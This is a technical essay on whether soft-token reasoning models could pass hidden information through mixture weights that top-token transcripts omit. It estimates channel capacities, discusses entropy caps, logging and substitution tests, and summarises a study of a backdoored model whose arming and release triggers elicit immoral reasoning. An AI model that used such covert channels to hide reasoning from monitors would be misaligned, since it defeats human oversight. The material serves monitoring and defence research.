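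Research on DNA data storage deals with the same problem. In one scheme, each stored letter is a mixture of the four DNA bases, and a reader estimates the mixture by sampling it several times. *Achievable Rates and Error Probability Bounds of Frequency-based Channels* (2025) describes this as a multinomial channel, in which the sender sets a probability distribution and the receiver sees only samples from it. *Coding Over Coupon Collector Channels for Combinatorial Motif-Based DNA Storage* (2024) gives the exact capacity for a related case, where each symbol is a set of k equally likely items and the receiver gets R random draws.

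That formula gives 34 bits per step for three draws from a set of three tokens, with a vocabulary of 152,000. The figure is below 49 bits because three draws reveal on average only 2.1 of the three tokens. One printed word accounts for at most 17.2 bits, so an ideal code of this kind could pass about 17 hidden bits per step. A real model would need to spread its message over many steps and correct for the missing tokens, and there is no evidence that any model does this.

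Sampling removes much more of the hidden information than rounding does. If a model signals only through the balance between two known tokens, replacing the weights with an equally weighted average of three sampled tokens limits it to 1.25 bits per step, including what the printed word reveals. The model's best strategy is to put all the weight on one token or the other, and occasionally split it evenly.

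These limits do not apply to Tang and colleagues' default version. Once both tokens have been sampled, it restores the exact ratio of their probabilities, including all the fine digits that plain averaging removes. It would also make concealment easier. Suppose a model gives a cover word a probability of 0.51 and a hidden word 0.49. Both are sampled in 75 per cent of steps, and the cover word always has the larger weight in those steps, so a transcript of the top tokens shows only the cover word. The hidden word appears in the transcript only when it is sampled alone, which happens in 12 per cent of steps. With plain averaging, the top token is whichever word is sampled at least twice, so the hidden word would appear in the transcript about half the time.

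### Exact weights against plain averages

Tang and colleagues compared probability weights with plain averages on six test sets. The small model's mean score was 31.38 per cent with probability weights and 31.50 with plain averages. The large model's mean scores were 41.55 and 41.27. Probability weights did better in seven of the twelve individual comparisons and plain averages in five. In this setting, the fine detail of the weights did not measurably improve the scores.

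This suggests that a developer who wants to limit the channel could discard the exact weights with little loss of accuracy. A plain average of random draws still roughly reflects the probabilities, since a likely token tends to be drawn more than once. Averages that ignore the probabilities altogether can hurt accuracy. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 collapsed when Zhang and colleagues weighted the five most likely tokens equally. A coarse version of the weights therefore seems to be enough, at least for models that have had no reason to use a finer one.

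This comparison does not rule out that a model trained to exploit exact weights could behave differently. Tang and colleagues' training objective depends on the probabilities of the drawn tokens and does not separately reward the ratio between them. If a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3 carried a useful signal that 0.6 to 0.4 did not, training could find it only indirectly. The models also started from ordinary text, trained for only 300 steps, and worked on problems they could often solve in words.

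The training target in *MUX* puts information in the weights, and using them to record the order of the tokens raised its GSM8K score by three points. Two other schemes that preserve the order gained a point or less. One of them did worse than equal weights on SVAMP, another set of word problems. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained a small network to recover each span from its mixture. The network did better with weights that record the order, although it could often infer the order from equal weights too. A harder test would be a task where the order or the exact proportions mattered and nothing else revealed them.

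### Printing the whole mixture

A program can fully record a plain average of three draws by printing the drawn tokens at each step, such as "four, four, thirty". Anyone with the embedding table can rebuild the soft token from that list. A top-token transcript is a poor choice here, because when all three draws differ, they have equal weight and there is no top token to print. A rounded mixture is almost as easy to record, as a list of tokens with the number of sixteenths beside each. For the default version of Multiplex Thinking, the log also needs the probabilities.

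Tang and colleagues publish such a record for one problem, which asks how many ways six cars at a red light can line up in three lanes with no lane empty. The model subtracts the arrangements that leave a lane empty, 729 − 192 + 3, and gets 540. At many steps all three draws agree. Where they differ, the alternatives are mostly interchangeable, such as "sounds", "seems" and "feels", or "So" and "Therefore". A few are more informative. "Permutation" and "sequence" appear together as the model identifies what kind of arrangement to count, and the digits 5 and 3 appear together as it restates the answer, which it has written both as 540 and as the equivalent formula 3! × S(6,3).

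A reader of this list sees every token that went into the soft tokens, but may still not know how the model interpreted them. The program draws new tokens at each step, so the three words at one step don't continue three separate sentences from the step before. Ten consecutive steps with three different words each would allow 59,049 readings, and the reader can't tell from the list which of them, if any, the model followed. Training could also give a combination of words a meaning that none of them has alone.

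## Do limits on entropy close the channel?

Limiting mixing entropy does not necessarily close the channel, even if it keeps every soft token close to a single word. Mixing entropy measures how widely one mixture spreads its weight, but leakage depends on how much a receiver learns from seeing that mixture rather than another the model could have produced.

### Spread and information

Two invented models illustrate the difference between a soft token's mixing entropy and the information it carries. The first always feeds back an even split between "four" and "thirty", whatever it has computed. Each soft token has a mixing entropy of one bit, but a receiver learns nothing from it because it never varies. The second always puts most of the weight on "four" and encodes information in the weight on "thirty", which takes one of 1,024 values from 0.03001 to 0.04024 in steps of 0.00001. Its mixing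 entropy never exceeds 0.25 bits, yet each soft token carries ten bits, and the transcript shows "four" every time.

In exact arithmetic, no entropy limit above zero closes the channel. Mixing entropy rises smoothly from zero with the runner-up's weight, so any positive limit leaves infinitely many weights to choose from. For example, a limit of 0.001 nats allows every runner-up weight up to about 0.0001. The capacity formula that Liu and colleagues use counts the values a receiver can distinguish and has no term for how spread out the weights are.

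Other limits do restrict information. *Cola2* (2026) describes a language model that compresses text into continuous vectors. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each vector's distribution and a reference distribution that is the same for every text. The paper's appendix shows that the average divergence is at least as large as the information the vector carries about the text. The penalty limits this information because it compares every possible message with the same reference, whereas mixing entropy is calculated separately for each mixture.

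### What a limit does once there is noise

An entropy limit keeps the soft token close to its top token's embedding. Under a limit of 0.18 nats, at most 4.4 per cent of the weight can lie outside the top token. It reaches that maximum only when it all goes to one runner-up, because splitting the same weight among several tokens would raise the entropy.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* measured an average entropy of 0.18 nats for QwQ-32B. The calculations below treat that figure as a ceiling at each step, although it was not one in those runs. A limit on the average would allow an even split between two tokens at one step in four, provided that the other steps used hard tokens.

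In the earlier example, which used the noise that Butt and colleagues added, the distance between two unrelated embeddings was 237 standard deviations of the noise. A runner-up weight of 0.044 moves the soft token only 10.4 deviations along the line between them, compared with 119 for an even split. With code points six deviations apart, two fit into this range, so the size of the weight carries one bit.

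Thangaraj, Kramer and Böcherer (2015), in *Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels*, give an upper limit for any code confined to a fixed range. For a range of R noise deviations, the capacity is at most

log₂(1 + R/√(2πe)) bits,

where √(2πe) is about 4.13. A range of 10.4 gives 1.8 bits. The full range of 119 gives 4.9 bits, a tighter limit than the 5.9 bits from Shannon's formula, which restricts the signal's average power but not its range. The entropy limit therefore removes most of the information in the size of the weight.

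### Which token is the runner-up?

The same small weight can carry far more information through the choice of runner-up. Suppose two soft tokens both put 0.956 on "four", but one puts the remaining 0.044 on "thirty" and the other puts it on "ten". If all embeddings are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the two are also 10.4 deviations apart. A receiver would confuse them only if the noise pushed one past the halfway point, 5.2 deviations away, which happens about once in 11 million times.

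With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, multiplying the number of wrong tokens by the chance of confusing any given one with the right token gives an error rate of at most 1.3 per cent. *Energy-Efficient Communication* (2011), a set of University of Illinois lecture notes, derives this union bound for perpendicular signals in Gaussian noise. The exact integral in the same notes gives about 0.3 per cent. The runner-up's identity can therefore carry up to 17 bits per step, as much as the printed word.

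Such a small weight can reveal so much because each candidate shifts the soft token in a different direction. The bit carried by the size of the weight does not add to the 17 bits, because the receiver can identify the runner-up only when the runner-up has nearly all of its permitted weight.

The table repeats the calculation for other limits, with the same noise and the same vocabulary.

| Limit on mixing entropy | Largest runner-up weight | Range in noise deviations | Bits in the size of the weight, at most | Chance of identifying the runner-up |
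|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 0.009 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.10 nats | 0.02 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 16% |
| 0.18 nats | 0.044 | 10.4 | 1.8 | over 99% |
| 0.69 nats (an even split) | 0.5 | 119 | 4.9 | practically 100% |

A threshold from the lecture notes explains the sharp change between 0.10 and 0.18 nats. When the number of candidates, M, is very large, the receiver succeeds if the signal is longer than √(2 ln M) standard deviations of the noise and fails if it is shorter. For 152,000 tokens the threshold is 4.9 standard deviations, which corresponds to a runner-up weight of 0.029 and a mixing entropy of 0.13 nats. Naming two runners-up at once would not work under the 0.18 limit, because each could have a weight of only 0.018, well below the 0.029 needed.

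The inequality from *Cola2* also gives an upper bound on how much any code can hide under these conditions. With the top token's embedding plus noise as the reference, the divergence is half the squared distance, measured in standard deviations of the noise, which is about 55 nats. So no code that stays within the 0.18 limit can hide more than 79 bits per step. This bound is loose, and it would not exist without the noise.

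### Similar embeddings and plausible words

The 17-bit figure depends on embeddings being close to perpendicular. At most 3,072 vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in the 3,072 dimensions of this example, but vectors pointing in random directions are nearly perpendicular. Among 152,000 of them, the one most similar to a given vector would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 to it, which makes the two only 4 per cent closer than if they were perpendicular.

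Unlike random vectors, real embeddings are often similar for words with related meanings. Even if every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5, an ideal receiver would still identify the right runner-up about 77 per cent of the time. A code could also avoid near-synonyms by using a smaller set of tokens, and a choice among a thousand well-separated tokens would still carry about ten bits.

The probabilities must also be plausible, which is probably a stricter limit. The mixture weights are the model's predictions, and after "43 multiplied by" they should favour numbers. To send "giraffe" as a runner-up with a weight of 0.044 at a temperature of 0.6, the model would have to score it only 1.8 points below "four". That would put it well above every sensible alternative, and running the same step with hard tokens would produce "giraffe" about once in 23 attempts. If the context leaves sixteen equally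 plausible runner-ups, the choice among them carries only four bits.

These figures again assume an ideal receiver, which the models tested so far are not.

Rounding can close whatever channel an entropy limit leaves open. If entropy is strictly capped at 0.18 nats, rounding each weight to the nearest eighth would set every runner-up's weight to zero and leave only hard tokens.

### Stopping when the model stays confident

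Existing methods use entropy for other purposes, and most of them restrict the channel only incidentally. Cold Stop, the early-stopping rule in Soft Thinking, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning after a set number of consecutive steps with entropy below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and lengths from 128 to 1,024 steps.

The rule is meant to end runs that have collapsed into repetition. With it, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 73.33 to 83.33 per cent on AIME 2024, a difference of three problems, and from 56.98 to 62.72 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Average output length fell by 12 per cent on AIME and 9 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

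Cold Stop is poorly suited to limiting leakage. It never alters a mixture, and it ends the chain only after a long run of nearly pure tokens, which can carry the least hidden information. A model that split its weight between two words once every hundred steps would never trigger it. Training might encourage such splits, since Tang and colleagues found that their models learned to exploit confidence-based stopping rules.

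### Soft tokens only at uncertain steps

Some methods use soft tokens only when the model is uncertain. *SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) switches to soft tokens when entropy rises above its level at the start of the current stretch of reasoning, and returns to hard tokens when entropy falls below that level. The paper reports average gains of 1.8 to 3.1 points.

Fu and Luo (2026), in *SeLaR*, make the choice separately at each step. Their program takes the three most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and divides the entropy by its maximum, log 3. If the result is at or below a threshold, the program samples a hard token. Otherwise it builds a soft token and then pushes it away from the top token's embedding:

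s′ = s + H (s − e₁).

Here H is the rescaled entropy, between 0 and 1, and e₁ is the top token's embedding. In the earlier example, "four", "thirty" and "ten" had mixture weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, so H is 0.84. The push changes the weights to 0.17, 0.65 and 0.18, so "thirty" becomes by far the heaviest. With an even three-way split, the nominal top token gets a weight of minus one third, which puts the result outside the embedding hull.

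The printed text doesn't show this change. At these steps, the program samples a separate token "for readable output" and feeds back the pushed mixture. A reader would most often see "four" while the model continued from a vector dominated by "thirty". Printing the top token of the original mixture would also be misleading.

On Qwen3-8B, soft steps made up 6.2 to 13.8 per cent of the reasoning, depending on the benchmark. The method therefore removes the soft-token channel from about nine steps in ten, but leaves it open at the steps where it can carry the most information. At a threshold of 0.5, every soft token has at least 16 per cent of its weight outside the top token even before the push, far more than an ideal receiver would need to identify a single runner-up through the noise in the example. A chain of 10,000 tokens would still contain about 1,000 soft tokens, enough for thousands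 of hidden bits with an ideal code. Whether the channel opens also depends on the model's predictions, so training could in principle teach the model to open it by making those predictions less certain.

Fu and Luo report an average accuracy of 83.56 per cent on Qwen3-8B, compared with 79.68 for sampled text and 76.99 for Soft Thinking. However, they chose each benchmark's threshold using scores on that same benchmark. With a single threshold of 0.5, the average was 80.86, which cuts the lead over sampled text from 3.9 points to 1.2. Without the push, accuracy fell to 75.74 per cent, so plain mixtures at uncertain steps did worse than sampled text.

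To see what the push does inside the model, they applied the logit lens at 200 steps where the top two tokens were close. Without the push, about 73 per cent of the mixture's ten leading words in the deep layers also appeared in the top token's list, and about 40 per cent appeared in the runner-up's. With the push, the figures were about 55 and 60 per cent. They conclude that both lines of reasoning stay active, but the push also transfers weight to the runner-up, so greater overlap with its list is expected. Either way, a token that the transcript often omits substantially affects the model's later layers, which is closer to leakage than anything plain Soft Thinking produced in similar tests.

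### Anchoring the mixture to a sampled token

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoTS*, blend a hard token with the mixture at every reasoning step. The program samples a token y and feeds back

x = (1 − α) e_y + α s, with α = p₂/(p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. Since p₂ cannot exceed p₁, α is at most one half, and the sampled token always keeps at least half of the weight. Unlike in SeLaR, the printed token is therefore always the main component of the vector. The program sets α to zero for certain mathematical operators and formatting tokens, and again once the reasoning ends.

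In the running example, α is 0.39. If the program samples "four", the final weights are 0.83 for "four", 0.14 for "thirty" and 0.04 for "ten", so the runner-up loses more than half of its original weight.

The reduction is much greater when the model is confident. If there are two tokens and the likelier one is sampled, a runner-up with probability q gets a weight of q². A probability of 0.044 becomes a weight of 0.002, which moves the soft token by less than half a standard deviation of the noise in the earlier example. The runner-up would need a probability of about 0.17 before an ideal receiver could identify it. But at a tie it still has a weight of 0.25, and the size of the weight can carry up to 3.9 bits, compared with 4.9 for an unrestricted mixture. These figures again depend on the added Gaussian noise, which CoTS doesn't use, and in exact arithmetic squaring a weight removes no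 information.

Yu and colleagues compared CoTS with earlier methods on six benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 81.85 | 71.82 | 76.27 |
| Soft Thinking | 70.21 | 73.86 | 78.04 |
| SwiReasoning | 83.02 | 76.55 | 76.49 |
| SeLaR | 77.15 | 58.78 | 65.15 |
| CoTS | 86.76 | 77.72 | 81.48 |

CoTS had the best average on all three models, while SeLaR fell below sampled text on all of them. But the averages give three sets of 30 competition problems the same weight as much larger tests. On Qwen3.5-9B, CoTS gained 5.2 points over sampled text, and 5.0 of those came from solving nine more competition problems. These results are from single runs, although competition scores on Gemma stayed between 81 and 83 per cent across four runs.

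On Qwen3.5-9B, α averaged 0.042, so most inputs were close to hard tokens. Fixing α at that average at every step lowered accuracy to 78.97 per cent. Replacing the formula for α with p₂/p₁, which lets the mixture completely replace the sampled token when p₁ = p₂, lowered accuracy to 78.51 per cent. Bounding the mixture's influence therefore did not reduce accuracy here and may have improved it.

### Hard tokens at uncertain steps

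Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reverse SeLaR's rule in *ThinkRouter*, which feeds back a soft token only when the top token's probability reaches a threshold and otherwise samples a hard token. They argue that a mixture of several unlikely and incompatible continuations acts as noise. Of these methods, *ThinkRouter* comes closest to a real ceiling on mixing entropy, because it prevents widely spread mixtures from reaching the next step.

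The tested thresholds, from 0.4 to 0.9, are too low to close the channel. At 0.9, a runner-up can have a weight of 0.1. The size of the weight can then carry up to 2.7 bits, and an ideal receiver can easily identify the runner-up. Preventing that identification under the noise in the example would require a threshold of at least 0.97.

On two competition sets and a science test, Qwen3-8B averaged 80.50 per cent with this method, 74.31 with Soft Thinking and 69.13 with sampled text. Choosing between hard and soft tokens at random gave 76.43. Each competition set had only 20 problems, because Xu and colleagues used the other ten to choose the threshold. The gains on programming tests were much smaller, and on Qwen3-32B greedy decoding did slightly better.

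SeLaR and ThinkRouter use soft tokens at opposite kinds of steps, yet both papers report gains over sampled text and Soft Thinking on the same three Qwen3 models. The benefit may come from something the methods share, such as the random sampling that plain Soft Thinking lacks. Xu and colleagues also found that switching randomly between hard and soft tokens beat Soft Thinking, on average, on all four models in their mathematics and science tests.

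Xu and colleagues found that their hard-token steps were mostly words such as "but", "alternatively", "verify" and "calculate", along with mathematical symbols and units. Their rule makes the model commit to a printed word at these points, so someone reading the transcript can see what it chose. SeLaR's rule uses mixtures there instead, which the transcript doesn't show.

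## Can a monitor read or test the weights directly?

A developer can also leave the channel open and inspect what passes through it. The program computes the mixture weights at every step, so it can save them all. A monitor, either a person or a second AI model, can then read the weights, or change them and see whether the model behaves differently. Reading the weights works only if the words in a mixture keep their ordinary meanings. Testing by changing them doesn't require this, but it covers only the inputs that someone thinks to try.

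### Three kinds of record

The program can save the top token at each step, the top few tokens with their weights, or the weights of the whole vocabulary. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, calculate the storage needed for Qwen3-8B, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. They study distillation, which trains a small model to match a larger one's probabilities, but a log of soft tokens would take the same space. The table uses their sizes of four bytes for a token's ID number and two for its value, and the last column assumes a chain of 10,000 steps.

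| Record | What it shows | Bytes per step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token only | One word | 4 | 40 kB |
| Top 15 tokens with weights | All of a 15-token mixture, part of a larger one | 90 | 900 kB |
| All weights | The whole mixture | 303,872 | 3 GB |
| Last hidden state | The whole mixture, after recalculation | 8,192 | 82 MB |

For plain Soft Thinking with 15 tokens, the second record is complete if it stores the weights at the precision the program used to compute them, because the program has already discarded everything else. If the program used four-byte weights, storing them as two-byte values would lose digits that might affect the soft token. Keeping those digits increases the record to 120 bytes. A log of Butt and colleagues' runs would need all the weights and either the noise or its seed.

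The hidden state, in the last row, takes 1/37 of the space of the full list of weights, and anyone with the model's output matrix and settings can regenerate every weight from it. A shortened list of probabilities would determine the rest only if it held at least 4,097 tokens. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a small model for 200 steps, the saved states gave exactly the same training loss as the live model at every step.

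More aggressive compression loses information. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) fits a token and its probability into three bytes, with seven bits for the probability. That allows only 128 levels, so if they are evenly spaced, a weight of 0.002 becomes indistinguishable from zero. Seven bits can still store averages of 50 random draws exactly, because every weight is a whole number of fiftieths. The plain averages in Multiplex Thinking would fit just as easily.

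The share of probability that a record covers is a poor guide to whether the record is good enough. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a study of distillation in which short lists of tokens kept 99.99 per cent of the probability but dropped ones critical to decisions about using tools.

Reading the weights takes more resources than storing them. With fifteen tokens at each of 10,000 steps, a monitor would have to read 150,000 tokens and their weights. Engels and colleagues warn that logging DiffusionGemma's intermediate predictions would make a monitor's input much longer and more expensive. Dropping tokens below a minimum weight, such as the 0.03 cut-off that worked for DiffusionGemma, shortens the list considerably. Much of what this removes is uninformative, since in late rounds, when the model was already confident, seven of the eight most likely tokens were close to arbitrary.

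The right threshold depends on how small a weight the model can detect. A threshold of 0.03 would miss little with the noise Butt and colleagues use, but without noise a much smaller weight could carry a message.

### The substitution test as a protocol

A substitution test asks whether the part that the transcript omits makes any difference. It can follow these steps:

1. Record a soft-token run completely, including any random draws, so that it can be repeated exactly.
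2. Choose one step, a span of steps or the whole trace.
3. Replace each soft token there with the embedding of its top token, and recompute everything that follows.
4. Measure the change in the next-token probabilities, the final answer and the behaviour of concern.
5. Repeat the test with control replacements of about the same size.

Replacing the soft token at a single step gives the cleanest comparison. The tester can keep the later inputs as recorded, which isolates the token's direct effect on later steps, or let the model continue freely, which also includes the effect of any change in the text that follows. But a message that the model repeats over nine steps will survive the loss of one, so the tester also needs to replace several consecutive steps at once.

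To test the whole trace, the tester can feed the top-token transcript back as ordinary text and ask for the answer. If the answers stay the same, the transcript was sufficient to produce them. This test keeps the original chain, unlike Butt and colleagues' switch to hard tokens.

The three measurements can disagree. Comparing next-token probabilities detects the smallest effects, but most small effects are harmless. Final answers matter more, but a model can reach the same answer for a different reason. The behaviour of concern might be putting a deliberate flaw in a program or relying on a leaked answer. A change of one percentage point in how often that behaviour occurs could matter more than a large change in phrasing.

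The scoring method also affects the results of these tests, because removing the reasoning steps can remove a model's cue for which word to name, as may have happened with the small ProsQA models. In another set of experiments, *The Illusion of Superposition?* avoided this problem by comparing only the probabilities of the two possible answers to each ProsQA question. Removing all the continuous steps then lowered the scores of four fine-tuned models by at most one percentage point.

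The choice of replacement can greatly change the result. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) tests an 8-billion-parameter model that feeds back hidden states, using problems the model had answered correctly. Replacing the states with zeros lowered accuracy by 66.7 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length lowered it by only 9.5. Most of the drop with zeros therefore seems to come from the abnormal input rather than from losing the information in the states. The top token's embedding is a safer replacement because the model has received it as input throughout training.

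A more revealing control is to swap soft tokens between two problems. Suppose "four" is the top token at one step in each problem, but the runner-up is "thirty" in one and "ten" in the other. Swapping the two soft tokens leaves both transcripts unchanged at that step. If each run then moves towards the other problem's answer, the weights carried information specific to each problem. Random disturbance could also change the answers, but not consistently in that direction.

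Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, removed and transplanted hidden vectors in models that feed back hidden states. Removing every vector changed 10.7 per cent of the answers, and transplanting a whole sequence from another problem changed 2.5 per cent. Transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95 per cent. The paper concludes that the vectors hold transferable plans, but these figures suggest that the answers depended on them only slightly. Small edits designed to favour the correct answer had larger effects, up to 24.1 per cent. These edits show that the vectors can influence the answer but don't establish that they normally do.

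### What a null result misses

If 500 independent tests find no change in behaviour, the true rate of change on similar inputs is probably below 0.6 per cent. This follows from solving (1 − r)^500 = 0.05 for the rate r. The result is weak evidence about unusual inputs. If a model used its mixture weights on one input in 10,000, 500 random tests would have about a 5 per cent chance of including such an input. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 tests.

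Averages can likewise hide effects that occur at only a few steps, so testers should report the largest effects as well as the mean, and focus on steps where the second-ranked token has substantial weight.

A null result can also mean that the model recomputed the missing information from the prompt or from earlier hidden states. The weights were then unnecessary in that run, but the model might rely on them when recomputing is harder.

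Existing tests have mostly found little dependence on the mixture weights, both in untrained models and after reinforcement learning. *The Weight of Silence* similarly reports that interventions on a chess model that reasons in hidden vectors showed no reliance on the vectors' contents, either before or after reinforcement learning. Models might still use this information under conditions that the tests didn't cover.

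### Reading thoughts that lie outside the hull

Most research on reading continuous thoughts concerns models like Coconut, whose hidden states need not lie inside the embedding hull. Researchers usually convert those states into lists of words with the model's output layer, but unlike a soft-token model, the model never uses these lists. The results are therefore indirect evidence about mixture weights, which may be easier to read than hidden states.

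Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for the steps of known solutions in the hidden vectors of two models based on GPT-2, one trained with Coconut and one with CODI. In one problem, Carmen spends ten minutes on each of three crosswords and five minutes on each of eight sudoku puzzles, and the model has to find the total time. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Starting from 70, their program checked whether 30 and 40 appeared among the ten most likely tokens at an earlier position, then whether the numbers that produce them appeared earlier still. It counted a solution as found only if every number appeared and each result came after the numbers used to compute it.

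| Problems and search rule | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all numbers must be in the vectors | 65% | 8% |
| Correct answers, numbers in the question allowed | 93% | 71% |
| Correct answers, best of five unrelated solutions | 7% | 2% |
| Wrong answers, numbers in the question allowed | 36% | 24% |

The low rates for unrelated solutions show that the lists don't contain every possible calculation. However, those solutions came from other problems, so many of their numbers were unrelated to the question. Wrong calculations using the question's own numbers would have been a stricter test. The gap between the first two rows shows that CODI's vectors mostly recorded intermediate results, not the numbers used to calculate them.

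Recovery fell quickly on longer problems. With numbers from the question allowed, it fell from 99 per cent for two-step solutions to 38 per cent for five-step ones in Coconut, and from 85 to 20 per cent in CODI, although few problems had five steps. Some failures were due to the search. In one case the model had apparently combined two steps into one, and in another it seemed to represent 30 per cent as "30" where the known solution had 30/100.

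The main limitation for monitoring is that the program needs the solution before it starts, so it can confirm that a model followed an expected method but cannot discover an unexpected one. It also worked least well on wrong answers, where an explanation would be most useful.

Other models are harder to read in this way. *Lapras* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about time series. In one worked example, each hidden thought was spread over the equivalent of about 22 tokens, and the sequence did not look like a shortened version of the written reasoning. Chang and colleagues found that the output layer's likeliest token matched the written step only 38 per cent of the time. A simple linear map, trained on examples, brought the hidden vectors much closer to the model's representations of written steps, so the vectors did contain information that the likeliest tokens missed.

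A monitor can also use a probe, a small classifier trained on internal vectors. Training a probe requires labelled examples, but the vectors don't have to be translated into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* tested ways of detecting whether a model had changed its answer because of a hint. Probes on the tokens of the final answer worked best for most tasks and models. Word lists from the hidden reasoning were useful in mathematics, where they often contained numbers from the calculation. On everyday questions, the lists were mostly unreadable fragments, and a purpose-built decoder produced the same empty phrase about "people" for every vector.

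The probes were not always reliable. On a different set of everyday questions, one probe's score fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A model with a trained backdoor

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a model to reason immorally while giving moral answers. The data covered 12,000 social scenarios, and GPT-4o wrote a moral and an immoral line of reasoning for each. The model was a GPT-2 that reasons in hidden vectors, as Coconut does, so its thoughts also lie outside the hull. Two special tokens in the prompt controlled its behavior. Training paired the first, the arming trigger, with immoral reasoning and a moral answer. The second, the release trigger, had no effect alone but led to an immoral answer when combined with the arming trigger.

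| Triggers in the prompt | Moral answers |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| Arming only | 91.7% |
| Release only | 93.8% |
| Both | 12.4% |

Testing the model without the release trigger would reveal almost nothing wrong. A substitution test that measured only final answers would also reveal almost nothing, because an armed model still gives a moral answer.

Ramjee then trained probes to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, and applied them to prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with neither. The probe on the first hidden vector was right 89.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell at each later vector, to 58.3 per cent at the sixth (chance is 50). Ramjee interprets this as the model planning harm early and then suppressing it, and recommends monitoring the first steps.

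The probe may be detecting the arming trigger rather than harmful reasoning, because the two kinds of prompt differ by that trigger in both the training pair and the test pair. A fading trace of the token would produce the same decline. The final answer could also depend on the trigger through attention, without using the hidden vectors. A third trigger that had no effect would be a useful control for the probe. Transplanting vectors from an armed run into a run with only the release trigger would test whether they carry the plan.

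### Measuring hidden information by its usefulness

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure hidden information without first decoding it. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The method compares a Receiver, which can decode the signal, with a Sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both answer the same audit question with and without the signal.

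Each reader's gain, written I, is its best score with the signal minus its best score without it. The steganographic gap and its normalised form are

Δ = I_rec − I_sen and Δ/I_rec = 1 − I_sen/I_rec.

When the Receiver gains from the signal and the gap is positive, the normalised form is the share of the Receiver's gain that the Sentinel cannot obtain.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips using "Sun" or "East" as code words for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel knew none of the code words and 0.29 when it had learned only "Sun" and "Moon". The gap was about zero when the Sentinel was the same model as the Receiver.

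An invented example shows how the measure applies to soft tokens. In half of a set of problems, the prompt contains a leaked answer, which the auditor removes before showing the problem to either reader. The auditor then asks each reader whether the model used a leak. At one step the model always mixes "four" and "thirty", with a weight of 0.35 on "thirty" if it used a leak and 0.25 if it didn't. The Receiver is the trained model, which gets 50 per cent right without the reasoning and 90 per cent with the soft tokens, a gain of 40 points. The Sentinel is a copy of the model from before this training, and it also gets 50 per cent right without the reasoning.

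| What the Sentinel receives | Its accuracy | Its gain | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token transcript | 60% | 10 | 30 | 0.75 |
| All tokens and weights | 70% | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| All weights, plus labelled examples | 88% | 38 | 2 | 0.05 |

The two readers get different versions of the reasoning, as in one of the paper's own experiments, where only the Sentinel saw an enciphered text. Here, this separates two kinds of concealment. Recording the weights removes the 10 points of the gap that came from the transcript's omissions. The other 20 points remain because the Sentinel can see the weights 0.35 and 0.25 but cannot interpret the difference between them. Labelled examples teach it the convention and remove most of the remaining gap.

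The measure reflects how useful the hidden information is, not how many bits it contains. Here a single hidden bit produces a large gap, while thousands of irrelevant bits would produce none. The gap also depends on the audit question. When Anwar and colleagues used a cipher that changes letters but not digits, the gap was near zero for solving the problem and large for detecting remarks about being tested.

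The method needs a signal that both readers can replay, decisions that can be tested safely, and effects that appear during the audit. Full records of soft tokens meet the first condition. But the audit would miss an instruction that the model acts on much later, and a model that recognised the audit could answer badly to shrink the gap.

Models trained on ordinary text read soft-token mixtures poorly, so a Sentinel may do worse because the input is unfamiliar, even if there is no secret code. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels of different ability. A Sentinel trained on mixtures from other tasks would be especially informative.

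### Is a complete record enough?

A record of the tokens, their weights and any noise lets an auditor rebuild every soft token exactly, rerun the model from any point and apply better tools later. Suleymanzade and colleagues proved that a code like the one in *MUX* can be recovered from the weights. Models that start from ordinary text also begin with ordinary meanings for their tokens, which makes DiffusionGemma's lists fairly legible. In tests that used only its final text, Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as the standard model it is based on.

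But training can give the weights a private meaning, as in the leak example. A convention could also depend on how a weight changes across ten steps, and then no single list would look unusual. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that calling such vectors interpretable risks mistaking deceptive reasoning for harmless reasoning. They also expect that heavy training on final results alone might make a model's internal states much more opaque.

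Some tools do not depend on a word list. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies a pair of networks in which one describes an internal vector in free text and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so a description could in principle capture a meaning that no single token has. A description could also help the second network rebuild the vector without being true, so auditors would need to check it against the model's behaviour.

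The substitution test, which replaces the mixtures with their top tokens, provides that check. If the behaviour of concern doesn't change, a secret convention did not matter on those inputs. If it changes in a consistent direction that the listed words cannot explain, the auditor has good reason to suspect a convention and to train a probe for it. At 90 bytes a step, a truncated mixture is small enough to record routinely, so the auditor can spend their effort on these tests.

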